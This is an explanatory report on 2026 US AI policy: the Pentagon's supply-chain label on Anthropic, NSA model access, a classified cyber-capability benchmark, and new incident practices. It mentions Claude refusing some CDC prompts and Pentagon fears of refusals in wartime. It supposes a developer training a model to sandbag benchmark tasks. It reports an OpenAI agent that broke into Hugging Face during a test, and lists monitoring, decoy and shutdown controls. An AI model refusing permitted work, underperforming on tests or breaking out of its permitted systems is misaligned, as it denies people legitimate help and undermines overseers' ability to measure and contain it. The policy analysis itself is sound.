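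The government has since dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Neither side disputes that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. But Anthropic still trains the model, and the Pentagon fears that Claude might refuse an instruction when lives are at stake. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

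Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product. Michael argued more bluntly in November that a company that restricts weapons work is a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain because that chain is full of weapons developers.

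Anthropic replies that it kept only two restrictions, both contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing. It argues that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI can now do with data about Americans. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It believes the government punished it for speaking publicly about these limits. The Pentagon's conduct gives this argument some support. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security in the same week that he announced it was a danger to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael e-mailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

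Part of the dispute is about how much testing can show. Pentagon staff and the cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Good tests should reveal most unwanted refusals before anyone relies on the model, but they cannot cover everything that might come up in a war. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

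But Rao's point applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon's remaining argument is that it distrusts Anthropic, which is a good reason to buy from another company but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude.

### How the NSA used Mythos, then lost part of it

Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon has publicly explained how the agency could use Mythos Preview while the label was in force. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products, so some use was still allowed, but that grace period is a poor justification for adopting a new product.

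A better explanation may be that the NSA did not buy anything. The label restricts procurement, and Anthropic says it committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national-security customers. Officials may also have decided that the model was too useful to refuse, as Michael's comments in May suggest. In November he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, which does not rule out cyber defence.

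Some NSA analysts lost access to Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, for a different reason. On 12 June the Trump administration imposed export controls to limit foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company temporarily disabled the models. One person familiar with the matter told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

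*The Economist*'s source said that the red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The two explanations are consistent if the red teams had no contract of their own and so lost the right to use the model when Anthropic withdrew it from other participants. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy that the Pentagon has deployed, so the analysts may have been using Mythos 5 on servers outside the NSA's control. Or the NSA may have had a copy but stopped using it because its permission had ended.

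In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. According to GovConWire, his department did not specify how many partners there were or how it had chosen them. It is therefore unclear whether the NSA's analysts were among them.

### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged the two labels in different courts, won one case and lost the other:

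| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the label | The label is in force |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She pointed to the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

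The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. It also held that a supplier can be a risk under FASCSA without intending harm. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malice, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The two courts disagreed largely because the two laws are worded differently, but they also drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motives from much the same facts.

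On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided in the latest reports, from late November, so the FASCSA label apparently remained in force going into December 2026.

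Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) considers this one more promising than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

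### What the government's access rested on

No law required Anthropic to give Mythos Preview to the NSA or CAISI, and CISA had no legal right to it. The company chose which agencies to give access, and it continued working with the government while suing it, partly out of goodwill and partly because it needed allies in Washington. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June asked developers for early access to their most capable models but left participation voluntary.

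Government decisions caused the biggest interruptions. Trump's February order led NNSA to stop work with Anthropic, and the June export controls led the NSA to lose Mythos 5. A secure network and cleared testers did not protect against either decision. The NSA might have been better protected if it had its own contract and its own copy of the model, but a president could still have ordered it to stop using the model.

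Officials discussed the Defense Production Act, which might have allowed Hegseth to demand Claude without Anthropic's agreement. He raised it in February to get unrestricted military use, not testing, and then chose the label instead.

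## June 2026: the executive order and the NSA's classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the order is about defending American computers against hackers who use AI. In section 3, Trump ordered a classified test of how well commercial models can hack. He also asked developers to give the government their most capable models before giving them to selected outside organisations.

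### What section 3 requires

The official text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the work to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, to:

- develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model";
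- design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it next.

The Treasury has no obvious expertise in testing AI models, but Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the administration's response to Mythos, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). The three officials had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, so it could contribute to the benchmark, but Trump did not mention it by name.

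The threshold depends on what a model can do. Biden's 2023 reporting rule used the amount of computing that went into training, which a company could calculate before it started. That measure was easy to apply but a poor guide to hacking skill. A capability threshold fits the danger better because it would cover a small model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. However, nobody knows for certain whether a model is above the threshold until someone tests it.

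The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. Trump assigned "such a determination" to the director just after the clause about setting the threshold, so the phrase may refer only to setting it. Hickok and most other commentators take it to mean that the director also rules on each model.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to trusted partners on 30 September and to the public on 1 November. The dates and scores here are invented, but the steps come from the order.

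In early August, the developer asks the government whether the model is covered. It can ask while the model is still under development. Trump set no deadline for the answer.

The government then tests the model on the benchmark. The tasks are secret, but they probably include finding unknown flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. If there were 100 tasks and the threshold were 60, a model that completed 70 would exceed it. Section 3 contains nothing about safeguards, so the developer and the government have to agree on whether to switch them off for the test.

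The NSA director then decides whether the model is covered. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon, but he doesn't need their agreement. NIST has a say in building the process, but Trump left it off the list of those the director must consult about this decision. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might see a full report or learn only that its model is covered.

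The government can get access to the covered model as early as 31 August, 30 days before the partners receive it. Officials can use this time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The 30 days are a maximum, so the developer could offer ten days, starting on 20 September. The two sides also have to agree on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

Meanwhile, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. They might pick a company that makes operating systems, a large bank and an electricity supplier. The partners get the model on 30 September, and the public gets it on 1 November.

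Trump counted the window's days back from the release to partners and set no minimum gap between that release and the public one. Some news reports get this wrong. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the window as 30 days before public release. In this example, that would start it on 2 October, after the partners already had the model.

The window also doesn't include the time needed to run the benchmark. To have a decision by 31 August, the government might need some form of the model by mid-August, more than six weeks before the partners get it. The developer can do its own testing during those weeks, so this need not delay the release, but the total lead time is longer than the window stated in the order.

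If officials find something alarming on 20 September, they can ask the developer to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to make it wait. Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, including the power to impose export controls, which it used on Anthropic's newest models ten days later.

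Section 3 does not mention foreign governments. PPC Land (2026) reported that while the 90-day draft was circulating, some people worried the window could stop companies from sharing models with allied countries' testers. The signed order does not prohibit a developer from giving UK AISI the model on or before 31 August. But Trump wrote that the government gets access before "other trusted partners", and a developer eager to please Washington might take this to mean everyone else should wait.

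### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

The leaked draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, has almost the same section 3 as the signed order. The main difference is that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted, where the draft had only the director of NIST. The wording on the NSA director's role and the ban on licensing is identical.

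Several people reportedly helped stop the signing. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but remained influential, at first signalled that he could accept the draft, according to The Decoder. The night before the ceremony, he began to object that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations might abuse it. He called Trump the next morning. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called too, although Musk denied this. Gizmodo also relays a more mundane explanation from Politico, that leading chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

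The companies were divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a voluntary system. Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some companies in the talks wanted a window of around 14 days.

Others wanted the government to have much more power. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. According to Kahn, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing for control of the testing.

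Wiles then worked with Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to revive the order. WIRED reports that Trump approved it on the evening of 1 June because he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when some officials wanted it mandatory. Axios also says Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the ban on licensing. The ban was already in the leaked draft, so they must have won that argument before the ceremony.

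The shorter window makes the work more manageable for agencies as well as companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had been covered, agencies would have had about six models to examine at once under the draft, but only about two with 30-day windows. They would, however, have had a third of the time to examine each model.

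Sacks said that 30 days was a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. He added that the framework is meant only for models with a step-change in cyber capabilities, not every new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. The order contains no such rule. If the NSA director set the threshold just below Mythos Preview, it would cover every later model that matched Mythos, however small the improvement on its predecessor. Within a year or two, that could be most new frontier models. To cover only step-changes, the director would have to keep raising the threshold, which makes sense only if defences improve as fast as the models do.

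### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that had divided the testing of frontier models among agencies.

Trump gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA director until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The NSA director was to act through the agency's AI Security Center. One threat Trump named was malicious distillation, in which an attacker collects many of a model's answers and uses them to train a copy. The partnerships may include shared intelligence about threats, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, and better security for data centres.

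CAISI is missing from this list. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department appears in the public text, and the Commerce Secretary is not among the 15 officials Trump addressed the memorandum to. Under NSM-25, CAISI had been developers' main contact in government.

Trump did not abolish CAISI's testing work. CAISI's agreements with developers are separate documents, and rescinding NSM-25 did not dissolve the TRAINS Taskforce because NSM-25 had not created it. The new partnerships mainly aim to protect models from theft, while CAISI tests for the harm models could do to others. Both involve red-teaming, so a developer could receive requests from both CAISI and the NSA. Trump told agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable" but put nobody in charge of this.

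Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that NSPM-11 gives the NSA's AI Security Center the central role in AI defence for the national-security agencies. This slightly overstates the memorandum, which mentions the Center once and gives the same task to the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

The two memoranda differ most in what they ask agencies to test for:

| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
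|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) led unclassified tests; the NSA and the Energy Department had to develop classified ones | Agencies test the AI they adopt; the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence standardise the methods |
| What they look for | Whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, among other dangers | Whether a system is reliable, secure and controllable |
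| What is secret | The security agencies' tests and an annex | Some of the testing methods, and an annex due by 3 September |
| Who reports to whom | Agencies sent test results to the institute within 30 days; the institute and the Energy Department reported to the president every year | The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence send their methods to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director |

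In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues that Biden had sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian body and Trump has brought it in-house, while Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Horowitz has a good case on military use, where both presidents wanted commanders to remain responsible for what AI does. But testing for danger has changed a lot. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no nuclear evaluations, no plan for chemical and biological tests, and no duty to share results with a central body. Three days earlier, Trump had ordered new tests for cyber danger, but he did not replace Biden's other testing provisions.

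NNSA can still test models for nuclear risks, because its testing predates NSM-25 and it has its own authority over nuclear secrets. But it no longer has a presidential instruction to evaluate each model within 30 days and report the findings, unless Trump put something similar in the classified annex.

NSPM-11 also affects access to particular companies' models. Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. One such policy is that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or alter a system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop using a company's models in its daily work but continue testing them for danger, a distinction missing from Trump's February order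 to stop using Claude.

### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

The NSA helps design the benchmark, and its director sets the threshold and, on the common reading of the order, decides which models exceed it. If he sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model will be released without the extra precautions, and if he sets it too low, companies will spend weeks on reviews of harmless ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process could notice either mistake.

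The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government under contract. They have secure facilities, staff who know AI and cybersecurity, and existing links with the agencies. The government restricts their outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Agencies already authorise cloud services this way, after outside assessors inspect them.

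The proposal would take time and money, although existing contracts and facilities keep the cost down. The delay would matter less if the assessors worked during the benchmark stage, before the 30 days begin. A bigger weakness is that some of these centres depend on funding from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but less independent of the NSA, whose standard they would be checking. They could still catch technical errors, such as a task that a model can solve by a trick, because pointing out a faulty task does not require challenging the NSA's policy.

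Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that the director must consult three other offices, and that the NSA knows more about real cyberattacks than any alternative. A wrong decision also does limited harm while the framework is voluntary, because a company can ignore it. These replies are reasonable, but consultation works as a check only if the other offices have the staff to test the NSA's conclusions themselves.

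### Can a secret benchmark be fair?

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is above the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The congressional intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can ask for secret briefings, but their members can't tell the public much about what they hear.

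Publishing the tasks would show attackers which exploits the government can detect. It would also let developers train on the tasks, and the scores would then no longer measure hacking skill. If the threshold were 60 of 100 tasks, a model that could complete only 50 without having seen them might complete 90 after training on the published tasks and their solutions, and the NSA would wrongly conclude that it was covered. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could instead train a dangerous model to fail those tasks.

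Even though the benchmark is classified, a developer that submits several versions of a model and learns each time whether it is covered can gradually work out where the threshold lies. The NSA could make this harder by limiting the number of submissions or changing some of the tasks.

Both arguments for secrecy are strong for the tasks but weaker for other information about the benchmark:

| What the NSA could publish | Risk | Benefit |
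|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Attackers learn what the government can detect; developers train on them | Outsiders could check the whole test |
| A general description of the threshold | Attackers learn roughly which abilities worry the NSA | Developers could judge when to ask for a review |
| Models' scores | Criminals learn which model to try first | Outsiders could compare models and follow trends |
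| The number of models tested and covered | Very little | Congress and the public could see how widely the NSA applies the test |

The NSA could publish the last of these without much difficulty, and probably a general description of the threshold too. It could also publish old tasks after replacing them, so that outside experts could judge their quality.

Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State, has a different objection. He told Federal News Network that classified tests and nondisclosure rules will delay getting the models to people who defend networks. The effect of that delay depends on how the developer would otherwise have released the model. If the developer would have released it to everyone on 31 August, the window delays defenders by a month, but it delays attackers by at least as long. If the developer would have given it only to selected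 defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the window delays those defenders, and the public's only extra protection comes from whatever the government fixes in that time.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

Trump set no criteria for trusted partners beyond the general aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. A partner gets a powerful model before its competitors do, and can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses first. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this lets officials choose which organisations gain an advantage, and that those left out may be less prepared for new attacks.

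Officials could use the selection to punish companies. They could keep a bank or software maker off the list because its chief executive had criticised the president, or hinder a developer by objecting to its proposed partners or being slow to agree. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The fear had a recent basis, as the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before Trump signed the order. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, gave a similar warning, though he otherwise had some praise for the order.

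The best reply is that the White House already had this influence, since it had stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos Preview before any framework existed. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the order partly because the alternative is for officials to make such decisions through private channels with no stable rules. Under Trump's wording, the government is also to "collaborate" with developers on the choice, which gives neither side an explicit veto.

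A framework without criteria is only a small improvement on private channels, though. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, a company might qualify if it maintains an operating system that hospitals use or runs part of the electricity grid. Officials could still exclude a company that qualified, but they would have to explain why. Publishing criteria is also much less risky than publishing a benchmark, since attackers already know that operating systems and power grids are important.

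Most organisations will never be partners, and Trump's plan for them is a Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and distributes the patches. A small hospital that gets the patches quickly might not need the model, but it does need someone to install them. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cybersecurity executive, told Federal News Network that technical findings could overwhelm organisations without enough staff.

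### What a voluntary framework misses

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the framework will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find problems. Developers have a reason to stay out, because a company that takes part may release its model later than one that doesn't. The companies that decline may also be those that do the least testing of their own.

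Foreign developers are unlikely to give the NSA their models before release. Ropes & Gray points out that sharing a model with an American signals-intelligence agency could cause them legal and security problems at home. The NSA can still test their open-weight models after release, but by then attackers can download them too.

These gaps matter less if the companies that take part have the best models. Suppose officials use one company's model to find and fix 200 flaws in government systems during September. If a competitor that didn't take part releases an equally good model in October, attackers can't use it to exploit those 200 flaws, though it may find others. The benefit disappears if the competitor's model is better at hacking.

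Sacks and Ropes & Gray worry about the opposite, that companies will soon have no real choice. Ropes & Gray expects that if many companies join a framework, it will become the standard by which others judge a company's conduct. Companies that stay out would then face informal pressure and reputational damage, in the firm's view. The administration has denied any wish to control releases in general, saying on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models (Fortune, 2026). Companies also know that the government can hurt them through contracts or export controls, so some may take part mainly to stay on good terms with it.

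Taking part has its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems would hold sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, which would make those systems a tempting target for hackers. The order requires protections against outside attackers and disloyal staff, but each developer has to judge whether those protections are good enough.

### Only cyber

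The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that is mediocre at hacking but accurately explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous would fall below the threshold. Hickok also objects that the order leaves out privacy, civil liberties and other public safety questions, and Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* makes much the same criticism.

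There are good reasons to begin with cyber. Mythos Preview had just made that danger clear, while the evidence on other dangers was more disputed. Testers can also check quickly whether an attack works, which suits a short review, and defenders can fix the flaws that testing reveals. A month's warning that a model could help with a biological weapon would be less useful, because nobody could protect the population against it in that time. The developer would instead have to strengthen the model's safeguards or delay the release.

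CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its agreements with developers. But a model that is dangerous only in biology has no covered status for its developer to ask about, no set period for giving officials access, and no public procedure for choosing which vaccine makers or health agencies should see it first.

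## June to December 2026: how the new arrangement has worked

By the week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though it continued testing them. In early August the White House said the voluntary framework for cyber tests was complete, but it did not release the details.

### June: CAISI stops publishing

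National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave CAISI the instruction, according to anonymous sources in a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times. They said the halt applied while agencies put the order into effect. Some officials took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over how the government evaluates models. The sources also worried about the centre's future without its public work.

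OpenAI had asked for the opposite a week earlier. In a policy blueprint, it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests. OpenAI had practical reasons to prefer CAISI. It had worked with the centre since 2024, and a security agency it knew less well might decide a model was risky and slow its release.

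In her quoted remarks, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Stronger evidence of the halt came later. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

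If the halt was meant to last only until agencies had built the framework, it should have ended in August. There is no public explanation for why it didn't. Officials may have thought implementing the order would take longer than writing the framework, or they may have come to prefer secrecy.

### What the public lost

The public lost reports like the two CAISI published on DeepSeek's open-weight models. Senator Budd cited both when he asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing. Anyone with the right hardware can download and test DeepSeek's models, so CAISI disclosed little that others could not find out themselves, and other researchers could check the results for mistakes.

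A series of such reports is more useful than any single one because it can show how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose CAISI finds that the best American model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the best Chinese model completes 40. If a new Chinese model completes 60 eight months later, readers could estimate that China was about eight months behind. In its AI Action Plan, the administration treats dangers in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have, so the length of the lag matters a great deal. Without the reports, the public has to rely on what officials and companies claim about it.

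Outsiders can't repeat a test of an unreleased American model. The institute that became CAISI published an overview of its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but since June the public has had to rely on developers' accounts and whatever Britain's institute publishes.

The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison works for the DeepSeek reports, but less well for a new model that is very good at hacking, because publishing its score could show criminals which model to try, a risk that crash-test scores don't create.

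### August: the framework is complete but secret

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An unnamed White House official said that the agencies had met their deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

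These statements show that the agencies had finished a design, which did not require testing any models. The talks on next steps suggest that some practical arrangements with companies were still unsettled.

Lawmakers soon attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit, and Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had criticised the testing framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports an allegation that the administration could use the framework to hide manipulation of AI and corruption. The allegation is about what secrecy makes possible and is not evidence that anyone has done this, but the administration could rebut it more easily if it published the rules.

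According to the Federation of American Scientists, there were still no established criteria for choosing trusted partners on 9 October, two months after the framework was completed. The Commerce Secretary's choice of trusted partners for Mythos 5 in June does not show how they would be chosen under the framework, because he approved them under export controls more than a month before it was completed.

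### The NSA wants "all" models

The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order gives the NSA no power to demand a model.

The wish may follow from how the benchmark works, since the NSA can't be sure whether a model is covered without testing it. If companies release 20 models in a year and 4 are above the threshold, the NSA might have to test all 20 to find the 4. On this reading, the deputy director wanted a short test of each new model, which could run on the developer's own servers.

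The deputy director may also have wanted lasting access to every model, including for the NSA's own work. The agency had used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own systems and would have similar uses for later models. Lasting access would be a much greater burden on developers, who would have to supply computing power and trust a signals-intelligence agency with a hacking tool. The order fits the narrower reading better because it provides at most 30 days of early access, and only to covered models.

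Either reading goes further than David Sacks's assurance in June that the framework was meant only for models with a step-change in cyber capabilities. The two statements are compatible if the NSA screens every model quickly and fully reviews only a few. A developer would still have to submit each model to find out whether it needed the full review.

### Which developers and models have taken part?

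There is no public list of participants. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the most likely participants, since all three have testing agreements with CAISI and signed a White House accord in September. But a company can do both without asking the NSA to test a model for the new framework.

No model has been publicly identified as a covered frontier model. The obvious candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. A full 30-day window before its release would have opened in August, when the White House had still not disclosed when companies would start. OpenAI could have agreed to a shorter window or shared the model with the government under its older agreement with CAISI. It is not publicly known whether the NSA director ruled on Astra.

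A developer's system card would show that the framework was in use only if it mentioned the classified benchmark, the NSA director's decision, or the period of early access for covered models. A statement that the US government had tested the model would not be enough, because CAISI can test a model under its own agreement and NNSA can test one for nuclear risks.

A developer that leaves all this out may still have taken part. The order requires the government and the developer to agree on confidentiality, which might prevent the developer from announcing a result. A company might also prefer not to advertise that the NSA considers its model dangerous, although the label could attract some customers.

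### September: the White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, during training and use, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check that these controls work (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). An external auditor and an independent committee of each company's board provide further checks. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

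On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for the controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

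The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, while the auditor checks whether the company is monitoring its models properly. Either check could miss a risk that the other would detect. A company with excellent controls may still have a model that would be very dangerous if a spy stole it, and an unmonitored model may do damage even if it scores low on the benchmark.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments. The December dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but don't specify how thorough an audit has to be.

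Officials and companies also discussed cryptography at the December meeting and repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The wording leaves open a threat that is slow or affects only some systems. CNA's report of the statement includes no evidence for the assessment, so outsiders have little basis for judging how reassuring it is.

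### The Super Intelligence Force

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order changes no statute and does not require agencies to rewrite existing contracts or presidential actions, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). For now, both terms have the same legal meaning. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

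On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is to consult companies, operators of critical infrastructure, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

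Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also on the force. He wrote the memo that justified labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was still fighting that label in court when Trump announced the force. Anthropic therefore has to discuss safety policy with a group that includes one of its main opponents in government.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He worries that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The appointments support his view, but the broad list of people the force is to consult suggests that its work extends beyond security. The report should show whether it does, if the White House publishes it.

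### October: what to do when a test gets out of control

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. The NSA's benchmark also measures hacking ability, so government testers need to prevent similar accidents.

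CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such cases on 16 October. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend:

- giving an agent access only to the systems and information it needs, and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway;
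- planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area;
- having a way to shut the agent down if it misbehaves or the monitoring fails;
- keeping the model's weights and the test environment so that investigators can study what happened.

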